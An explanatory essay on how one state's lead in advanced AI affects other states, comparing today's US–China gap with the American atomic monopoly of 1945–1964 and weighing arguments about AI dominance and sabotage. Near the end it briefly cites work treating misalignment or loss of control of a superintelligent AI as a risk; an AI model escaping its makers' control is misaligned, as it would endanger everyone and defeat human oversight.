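# How One State's Lead in Advanced AI Affects the Security of Other States

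## How one state's lead in AI affects other states

Artificial intelligence changes what armed forces, intelligence services and economies can do, but states do not all acquire it at the same time. When one state has much better AI than the rest, its lead creates problems for many states, not only its main rival. Countries such as Japan, India and Malaysia must ask whether their defences still work, whether their allies can still protect them, and whose AI systems their ministries and factories run on.

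The leader is the state whose companies or government have the most capable AI at a given time. A third state is any state other than the leader and its main rival in the AI race. A middle power is a third state with real economic or diplomatic weight but no AI industry able to match the American or Chinese one at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest capability then available. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle powers of AI.

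In the United States, companies developed advanced AI before the government did. Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The government therefore has to obtain the technology from companies that may object to how it uses it. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and labelled the company a supply chain risk while the US military was using Claude to support operations in Iran.

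### Who leads in late 2026, and in what

A state can lead in the quality of its best model, in computing capacity, or in how much its armed forces and economy use AI. The United States clearly leads in models and computing capacity. There is much less evidence about which state leads in use.

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average over that period, and the gap has stayed between four and fourteen months. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then.

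CAISI's method assigns each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI fits this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which places every model on one scale. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a level on that scale and a Chinese model reaching it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 about 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high as DeepSeek V4's.

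Chinese accounts describe the gap differently. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. This is not just propaganda, since Stanford University's AI Index gave 2.7% in the spring, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). A small percentage gap and a lag of eight months can both be correct. In NIST's results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. But GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a hard set of hacking challenges and DeepSeek V4 scored 32%, and on a software task that CAISI had kept private, they scored 78% and 44%. A test on which both models score close to the maximum can't show a difference between them, so a percentage gap depends heavily on which tests are included.

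On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI belongs to the rival state's government, so its findings warrant some caution, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results. The hard tests are the relevant ones for a third state worried about what only the leader can do.

DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model, which means its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones seems to have shrunk during 2026. Epoch AI measures an average gap of four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), found that two recent Chinese open models performed as well on narrow cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two models were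 somewhat further behind on extended simulated attacks. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (December 4, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot took 93 days to reach the level of one closed American model, but its model scored 46 to 47 on a separate index, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

The gap may not keep shrinking. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three American resources that Chinese developers had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models, which they used to train their own (distillation). In November 2026 the US government and the American laboratories acted against all three. Parekh expects an American lead of nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a lead of at most nine months.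 These are forecasts by commentators, and a nine-month lead would still be well within the range that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

China also has many strong AI developers, an advantage that rankings of the best models don't capture. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Foreign buyers have more sellers to choose from, and if one Chinese developer fails, others carry on.

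The American lead is far larger in computing capacity. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%.

The same is true of single sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports, in a summary from November 2026, that Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's more detailed entry, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common measure of computing capacity, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that pace continued, Horinger would have only about 3% of the largest site's capacity in early 2028, despite its own fast growth.

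Building more data centers will not close this gap, because the shortage is in the chips. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei's gain is partly offset because Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same two years. Multiplying the two ratios for 2028 puts the computing power of Huawei's output at about a hundredth of Nvidia's.

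A state can have the best models and the most chips and still get little out of them. Early factory owners used electric motors simply to replace the central steam engine, and it took time to find better ways to use them. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suspect that AI is at a similar stage. Their OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, draws on interviews with senior national security figures. One of them, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, compared a military that cannot absorb the technology to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

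The seven months and the 7% have no equivalent for military or economic use. The paper proposes two measures that would help: how much model output a country can produce at a given quality, and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. For now, the evidence is fragmentary. The American military has used Claude in a war. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the transfer of technology from civilian firms to its army, and Caixin Global lists China as ahead in robots. The use of AI is of particular interest to middle powers because, as Segal notes, several of them hope that spreading AI through their economies will count for as much as inventing it.

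### Four ways a lead affects a third state

The most obvious effect is a direct military threat. The marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to fix a ship's longitude, came out of commercial navigation in the eighteenth century. Pruet and colleagues point out that it also changed naval war, and that European navies could soon reach countries that had been beyond their range. Those countries had not been competing to build chronometers. An AI lead might have a similar effect if it produced better weapons, sensors or cyberattacks, whatever purpose the leading state built its models for.

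A lead in AI can also strengthen or weaken a third state's ally. Many states without nuclear weapons depend on extended deterrence, a stronger state's promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The promise is credible only if the protector has second-strike capability, the ability to survive a surprise attack and still strike back. For this, the United States, Britain, France and Russia rely largely on submarines that are very hard to find.

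Pruet and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. If a rival of the United States had the new sensors, Japan would be less secure even if no one had acted against it directly. If the United States had them, Japan would have a stronger ally but also a frightened, nuclear-armed neighbor in Russia.

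The second outcome is less safe than it looks because it could weaken strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear state gains by striking first or by rushing to build more arms. A state that fears its submarines are vulnerable may build more warheads or keep its missiles ready to launch at shorter notice. It is an open question whether AI will speed up science this much. The same paper quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think AI could even slow science down by making predictions from wrong theories accurate enough that researchers keep those theories.

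Depending on another state's AI makes a country vulnerable even if no one uses a weapon against it, because someone abroad can shut off the models that its hospitals, banks and ministries run on. Segal warns that the big technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Governments can also cut off access, as the United States did for foreign users of its strongest models in June 2026. The threat is most serious when the supplier controls a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that few firms control and that others cannot quickly replace.

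Lastly, the leader and its rival can draw a third state into their contest, as has happened to Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that China is renting, or will soon rent, a sizable amount of computing power there. Malaysia treated this as business, but Washington saw it as a way around its restrictions on selling chips to China, and chips rented abroad were among the targets of the American measures in November. Although Malaysia was not competing to lead in AI, the United States and China now dispute who its data centres may serve.

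### What a third state can do about it

One long-standing option for other states is to arm, which here includes building their own AI as well as buying weapons. If the important thresholds need far more computing power than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China can afford to reach them. Pruet and colleagues think that other states could then become militarily irrelevant unless they secured some kind of international agreement. If the thresholds turn out to be cheap to reach, a state can arm easily, but so can its neighbours and small groups.

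Arming also sets off the security dilemma. One state takes measures it regards as defensive, but its neighbour cannot be sure of that, feels less safe and arms in turn. Both spend more without becoming safer. AI probably makes this worse, because an outsider can count tanks by satellite but is unlikely to see what discoveries a model has produced inside a data centre.

A state can ally itself with the leader, with the rival, or with others in its own position. This is cheaper than arming alone, but the ally may stay out of a war or drag its partner into one. A state can also accommodate a stronger state by giving it some of what it wants before the demand becomes a threat. Or it can hedge by keeping useful ties with both powers so that it doesn't depend wholly on either. For example, a government might buy American cloud services and also run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.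 Hedging works as long as both powers tolerate it, and the Malaysian case suggests that their tolerance is limited.

The most dangerous choice for a state that is behind is preventive action, which means using force or sabotage now because it expects the balance to be worse later. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with two states, one ahead in AI and one permanently behind. The leading state can keep racing or agree to rough parity, while the lagging state can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If the benefits of AI grow gradually with resources, waiting is better, because an attack would harm the lagging state more than staying behind would. If capability jumps at some threshold and the jump brings a decisive advantage, the lagging state may expect to suffer more from waiting than from a war.

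On this reasoning, a seven-month lead is a minor problem for other states if AI improves gradually, but possibly an emergency if it improves suddenly. Whether a lead could bring dominance remains disputed. Governments' beliefs matter here as much as the facts, because a state that thinks it has time to respond has less reason to strike.

Few third states could cripple the leader's AI even if they wanted to. They are more likely to have to decide whether to cripple the AI of a neighbour that is pulling ahead with technology from abroad, or to find that data centres on their own soil have become targets.

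## The American atomic monopoly and the states left out of it, 1945–1964

Governments faced similar choices after 1945, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb. Its monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Many of the archives are now open, so historians can compare what governments said about the bomb in public with what they feared and planned in private.

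### Britain builds its own bomb

During the Second World War, the British government's Maud committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and predicted one by the end of 1943. A year after the committee reported, according to Andrew Brown, Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium isotopes. The minister in charge feared that Britain's pioneering research was becoming "a dwindling asset". British and Canadian scientists joined the Americans on the Manhattan Project, which produced the bomb in 1945.

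The partnership barely outlasted the war. In August 1946 the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which forbade Americans to share information about the bomb with any other country, with a maximum penalty of death. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, lists several motives: the Truman administration hoped to use the monopoly as leverage with the Soviet Union, the American military wanted exclusive control of the weapons, and a spy scandal in Canada had just exposed a British atomic scientist as a Soviet agent. Britain's expertise also made it the country most likely to build the next bomb, and American officials saw no advantage in helping it do so.

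Clement Attlee, the prime minister, kept asking for American cooperation but did not wait for it. On 8 January 1947, a small committee of ministers secretly approved a British bomb at its only meeting. The ministers responsible for spending were deliberately excluded because the country could not afford the project. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a British bomb whatever it cost. According to a former official, he said, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it."

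Historians attribute Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb to both security and prestige. Britain made the decision more than two years before NATO, the Western alliance, was founded in 1949, so it had no American promise of protection. Margaret Gowing, the official historian, concluded that Britain could be sure of an atomic deterrent only if it built its own. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018), a study of alliances and the spread of nuclear weapons, also quotes the programme's chief scientist, who thought that making a bomb was the test of a first-class power. Few scientists objected, and one participant interviewed for WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information* could name only Patrick Blackett and Henry Tizard as notable opponents. Britain continued the programme after NATO was founded, which suggests that an earlier American guarantee might not have stopped it.

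The United States and Britain resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958, twelve years after the McMahon Act. By then President Eisenhower was more willing to share nuclear technology. He also wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, when he had threatened Britain's currency to make it halt its attack on Egypt. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had alarmed the whole alliance. Britain also already had the bomb, so helping it would not create another nuclear state.

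Britain gave up some of its independence by relying on American weapons. It received sixty American Thor missiles, which it owned and manned, but the United States controlled the warheads. Britain's own missile projects disappointed, so it came to rely on Skybolt, an American air-launched missile. When the Kennedy administration moved to cancel Skybolt, Britain had to negotiate for Polaris submarine missiles instead. By the early 1970s it had four submarines with British-made warheads and could destroy Moscow without American help, but the missiles were American.

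### France, West Germany and Japan

France trusted American protection less than Britain did. French work on nuclear weapons began in 1954, four years before Charles de Gaulle returned to power and sped it up. Eisenhower's strategy, the New Look, threatened massive nuclear retaliation against communist attacks, but he did not use nuclear weapons to help France in Indochina. During the Suez crisis he opposed France as well as Britain. In 1959 de Gaulle asked him whether future presidents would "take the risk of devastating American cities" to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free.

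In 1946 it would have made little sense to ask whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend France, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb. French doubts about American protection grew as the American lead shrank. A state that relies on the leader for protection therefore has reason to worry when the leader's rival catches up.

France could also act on its doubts because the United States had little economic leverage over it. According to Lanoszka, the French economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's from 1950 to 1973, and by 1965 France was converting its surplus dollars into gold, which put pressure on the dollar. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and kept its nuclear force fully independent of American technology.

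West Germany and Japan accepted American protection, but with reservations. In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory in return for sovereignty, but the promise didn't cover production elsewhere. A NATO exercise in 1955 simulated a nuclear war that would have killed or injured more than five million West Germans, and in July 1956 the New York Times reported a plan to cut the US Army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote to Washington that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. By December 1957 West Germany had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons.

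De Gaulle ended that project in June 1958 because he wanted the bomb for France alone. West Germany did not try again, but it built a civilian nuclear industry that could have supplied plutonium for weapons. It also resisted early drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before signing it in 1969.

Lanoszka argues that allies judge a nuclear guarantee largely by the troops the protector stations on their territory. Those troops can fight, and an attack that kills them is likely to bring their country into the war. The timing of West Germany's decisions fits this argument well. Japan fits it less well, because its leaders wanted American ground troops to leave in the 1950s. As an island state facing no direct military threat, Japan valued American ships and aircraft more.

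China's nuclear test in October 1964 led Japan to reconsider its nuclear options. Within two months, a report for the Japanese cabinet's research office recommended investing in missile technology and nuclear power plants, which would give Japan the means to build a bomb later if it chose to. Japan accepted American protection while keeping that option open.

Scholars disagree about how far the alliances explain German and Japanese restraint. Some stress American threats to impose sanctions or withdraw protection. Lanoszka is more sceptical, noting that more than half of the thirty or so states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States. His evidence suggests that a guarantee works better at keeping an ally from starting a weapons programme than at stopping one already under way.

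### What the monopoly bought

The monopoly was much weaker at first than the word suggests. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* gives the number of American weapons at the time:

| Year | Weapons in the US stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while in March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten to meet an attack in Europe. According to *Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019), a book on why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, American planners expected to retreat from the continent, bomb Soviet industry over a long campaign, and mobilise an army to return. The American bomb therefore offered countries such as France and the Netherlands the prospect of liberation after a Soviet occupation rather than a defence against one.

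The bomb did not loosen the Soviet grip on eastern Europe, where Stalin's army already stood. In July 1947, for example, Moscow kept its satellites there out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. Stalin gave way in places where his stake was small and he would have had to push forward. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits out of the Black Sea, and dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan.

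In June 1948 Stalin went further and cut the road, rail and river routes to the western sectors of Berlin. He wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. He was challenging the only nuclear power directly, but he did so carefully. Soviet forces did not seriously interfere with the airlift that supplied the city, although jamming its radars would have badly disrupted it, and they let food and coal come in from the surrounding Soviet zone. In July the United States announced that it was sending sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. None could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviet government probably knew it. Stalin lifted the blockade in 1949 without preventing the creation of the new German state.

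Avey concludes that the monopoly affected how the Soviet Union confronted the United States but did not prevent the confrontation. The private record supports this. Stalin publicly dismissed atomic bombs as a way to frighten people with weak nerves, but he told his scientists that "Hiroshima has shaken the whole world." The Soviet leadership approved new air defences, mainly around Moscow, in the first week of the Berlin blockade, before any B-29s had reached Britain. The bomb was only one reason for caution. Stalin also had to consider American industry, and the German invasion had just done as much damage to his country as the atomic arsenal of the time could have done.

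Later nuclear powers have not found it easy to coerce weaker states either. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. States with a nuclear monopoly over their target got their way 16% of the time, and states without nuclear weapons did so 33% of the time (as reported in Perkovich 2017, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*).

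They offer three explanations:

- A nuclear strike is a poor way to achieve most aims, such as taking territory or making a government hand over a terrorist, so the threat is hard to believe.
- Using the bomb would bring sanctions, hostility and perhaps war from other states.
- The target usually cares more about keeping what it has than the coercer cares about taking it.

Nuclear states succeeded only ten times in the whole collection, and three of those successes are the same event, the withdrawal of Serbian artillery from Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. The collection would also miss any state that gave in out of fear before anyone threatened it. Sechser and Fuhrmann partly address this problem by also testing 348 territorial disputes, whether or not anyone had made an explicit threat. Nuclear states won concessions in 35% of them and other states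 in 36%.

Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, whom Avey quotes, find that nuclear states tend to prevail in crises against opponents without the bomb. This seems to contradict Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding, but the two are easier to reconcile because they define success differently. Beardsley and Asal count a crisis as won if the opponent drops its own demands, so their figure includes successful defence. Sechser and Fuhrmann measure only whether a state can force a change, and they accept that nuclear weapons deter attacks. Beardsley was also one of three reviewers in Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-15*, who praised Sechser and Fuhrmann's book but criticised it on different grounds.

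A nuclear monopoly does not always deter war. Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with nineteen in which neither side had the bomb. He argues that militarily weak states have more room to fight a nuclear power because they do not threaten it enough to make a nuclear strike worthwhile. A strong state such as the Soviet Union has to be more careful.

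### Proposals to stop the next nuclear state

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, a critic of most wars. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Russell then urged the states that favoured international control to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it admitted inspectors.

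In a lecture in Amsterdam, Bertrand Russell warned that western Europeans might become the "helpless victims" of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union (reported in October 1947; Papers Past, *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*). In a letter of May 1948 (printed in full in BRACERS, the catalogue of his correspondence), he passed on the opinion of military strategists that American bombs could not yet stop a Soviet advance to the English Channel. America would win in the end, he wrote, but Western Europe would be "lost to civilization for centuries". He thought the war would be worth while even at that price, though he preferred to wait until the West could hold its lines in Germany and Italy.

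Scholars still dispute whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that it does not. He reads Russell as proposing a conditional threat, intended to prevent war, that the Soviet Union could escape by accepting control. Blitz contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union at once and unconditionally. Russell's talk at Westminster School in November 1948 supports Blitz's reading, since Russell ranked the possible wars only for the case in which Soviet policy did not change.

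Russell told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated a preventive war, according to The Spectator (1996). Blitz attributes this statement to confused memory. Russell's 1948 letter is harder to dismiss, because in it he says he does not expect the Russians to yield without war. If someone makes a threat expecting it to fail, and would still carry it out, the threat is in practice very close to a plan for war.

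The American government rejected preventive war. In April 1950 its main strategy paper, NSC-68, called such a war "generally unacceptable to Americans" and warned that building a satisfactory international order would be difficult even after a victory.

Preventive attack came up again as China approached its first nuclear test. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or raiding them covertly, and his aides discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001), which collects declassified documents. The diary of Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, mentions an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities in its entry for a White House meeting on 21 June 1963. *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (Unredacted, 2014) shows that the State Department's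 published record omits the mention.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, by Burr and Richelson, is the most detailed history of the episode. It describes spy flights, satellite surveillance and an approach to Moscow about joint action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a joint military strike in mind, but either way the Soviet government wasn't interested.

The debate over whether to strike China's nuclear program continued under President Johnson into 1964. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options that included nuclear weapons. A Defense Department report quoted in The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* warned that any serious conflict with a nuclear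 China could mean 100 million deaths.

A calmer State Department study predicted that a nuclear China would go on much as before, with military probes, small border wars and support for revolutionaries, all of which existing policy could handle. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received it well, and The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits it with largely ending consideration of preventive war in his department. China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. China's neighbours bore some of the consequences. Besides the rethinking in Japan, Taiwan began its own nuclear weapons programme in 1967, and American officials spent years trying to shut it down.

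### How far the comparison with AI goes

Parts of Britain's experience apply well to AI. A country can have the ideas early and still fall behind because it lacks industrial capacity, which in AI means chips and data centres. A close ally can lose access through a decision in Washington, as foreign users of the strongest American models did in June 2026. Britain recovered its access after it had built its own nuclear weapons, which is an argument for middle powers to keep some AI capability even if they can't match the leader.

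The record of nuclear coercion is a poorer guide to AI. Nuclear threats often fail because the bomb is too destructive to use for limited aims. A state that leads in AI could apply pressure in small amounts, such as by slowing a country's access to models or raising the price, and could reverse it the next day. It would lose some customers and trust, but it would not break a taboo as strong as the one against using nuclear weapons. An AI leader may therefore win more concessions from other states than the nuclear powers did.

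AI is also easier to copy than the bomb was. Soviet spies, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on secrets of the bomb, but a state that knew the design still needed large plants to make the explosive material. Britain had veterans of the Manhattan Project and still took more than five years from deciding to build a bomb to testing one. Copying an open-weight model takes only a download. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, helps explain why China trails by months, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up. Restrictions on chips are the closest modern equivalent to the difficulty of making plutonium. They limit both which models a country can train and how many copies of a model it can run.

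The bomb and advanced AI also differ in who owns them. The American government owned the bomb, and President Truman did not let even the military hold it in peacetime. The leading AI models belong to companies that want to sell them abroad. A third state can therefore become a customer, an option Attlee never had, though the company or its government could later cut it off.

A rival's progress in AI is much harder to see than its progress towards a nuclear weapon. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and American aircraft and satellites had been watching the Chinese programme for years before its first test in 1964. AI development takes place inside data centres, and published benchmark scores help only for models that a developer chooses to release.

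AI has so far improved step by step, with no single event comparable to the atomic bombings of August 1945. American nuclear power also grew gradually, since two bombs in 1945 gave the United States less power than the 170 it had in 1949. But American officials in 1964 knew that they wanted to prevent China's first nuclear test and roughly when to expect it. A government worried about a rival's AI has no agreed event to watch for, which makes an attack harder to justify but also makes it easier to mistake an ordinary advance for a decisive one.

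## Could the first state dominate, and would rivals sabotage it?

A government has little reason to sabotage a rival's AI unless it expects the rival's lead to become decisive. Most people who expect this are thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The step before it would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people across those tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs.

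The argument for dominance has four premises:

1. AI takes over AI research and makes it much faster.
2. The leading state's advantage then grows, because its AI is better at improving AI.
3. The advantage turns into military power.
4. Other states can't find an answer in time.

The argument's conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together a 24% chance. Most governments would still find that alarming with so much at stake.

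### Faster research and a wider lead

Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this workforce made overall progress only ten times faster, it would do a decade of AI development in a year. They call the process an intelligence recursion, because each generation of AI designs the next without human researchers.

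AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building new AI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey predates today's models, and forecast dates for AGI have since moved closer.

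Hardware could slow the process. Ten thousand copies of a researcher would still have to share the chips they use to test their ideas, and a new chip factory takes years to build. But a general shortage of chips would probably hurt China more than the United States, which has about five times as much AI computing capacity.

A lead of the same length can also become more valuable if progress speeds up. If progress became ten times faster in both countries and China's lag stayed at its average of seven months, that lag would equal almost six years (70 months) of progress at the old pace.

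A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work, though. It can steal research, train on the leader's outputs or copy what the leader publishes. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the American research organisation RAND, raises this possibility. One contributor, Karl Mueller, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put it to better use. There is some evidence that a follower can keep up. China has stayed within fourteen months of the frontier since 2023, even as AI agents took on more of the engineering. However, published comparisons leave out models that laboratories haven't released.

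### From better AI to power over other states

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes the arrival of AGI for granted and asks what a state would gain from it. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington. It concludes that neither the United States nor China would dominate automatically. AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS lists five mechanisms that could shift power between the two countries:

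- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the technology

Losing control of its AI could ruin the first state to develop advanced AI, and so could political upheaval at home. A third state could be harmed without being attacked. Its exporters might be unable to compete with the leader's automated factories, or its voters might get most of their news through another country's AI.

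In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that when a technology changes many industries at once, states gain more power from using it widely than from inventing it. Germany was ahead of the United States in much of the science behind the new industries of the late nineteenth century. The United States still became the leading economy, because it spread new machinery across more of its industries and trained many more ordinary engineers to use it. In the 1980s Japan led in several electronics industries, but the United States benefited more from computers. On this view, a state's power will depend less on whether it builds the best AI model than on how many of its firms and public services can use a good one.

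Ding's cases unfolded over decades. Someone who accepts the first premise could reply that superintelligence would do the engineers' work itself and so speed up its own adoption. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains why this might not be enough. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, then training, then thousands of decisions by people whose interests conflict. Fearon expects the largest military gains to go to the state that makes its defence industry far more efficient than anyone else's, which may not be the state with the best model.

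Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI might make better battlefield decisions than generals do and would certainly make faster ones.

Better decisions help less than one might expect, because an opponent can be unpredictable. If a general chooses between two roads by tossing a coin, even the most intelligent enemy cannot foresee the choice. The German attack on France in 1940, Weisiger's example of a brilliant plan, was also a gamble, because the Allies could have encircled the attacking army if they had recognised the main thrust sooner. A military AGI might pick the best gamble available and still lose. Early versions would probably also have blind spots for an enemy to exploit.

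Speed is harder to counter, and Weisiger accepts that drone swarms acting at superhuman speed could overwhelm local defences. But in Ukraine, both sides have defended against drones with jamming and simple nets, and few machines would survive for long under modern firepower. An army run by AGI would need constant replacements, so the output of its factories would limit it. A victorious army would then have to govern, and the United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq even though it had ample military strength.

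Weisiger thinks cyberattacks are the area where AGI could most plausibly outdo people, but he argues that it would still have no reliable way into systems disconnected from outside networks. This is more reassuring for a missile base than for a port or a hospital, which need outside connections to work.

### Nuclear-armed states and everyone else

A rival with nuclear weapons may not need equally good AI to avoid being dominated. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes an invasion very unlikely. Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of destruction. A state with far better AI could therefore lose to one that cared more about the outcome.

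To escape this, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of those launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely against a large, well-protected arsenal, though this is less clear for a small one such as Pakistan's.

Rendall and his co-authors are less reassured. They suggest, using a comparison from two other scholars, that people who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon objects that such arguments have no limits. He argues that if a machine may have any power that physics allows, no defence is worth planning, and the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere. Fearon's position is more useful as a guide to policy, but it does not make an unforeseen weapon less likely. Rendall and his co-authors point out that viruses were also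 hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

Most third states have no nuclear weapons, so they lack this defence. Weisiger expects the gap to widen between armies that use AI well and those that don't. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state take land from a non-nuclear opponent, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A leading state that could not dominate China might therefore still dominate a middle power with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them.

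### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to act long before anyone has a superintelligence. A state that built one would either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. Either way the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower would have been destroyed if it attacked the other.

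Mutual assured destruction deters by threatening punishment, with retaliation against the attacker's cities after an attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works mainly by denial, because rivals would sabotage the project before the dangerous AI was ready, and the damage would fall mostly on the project itself.

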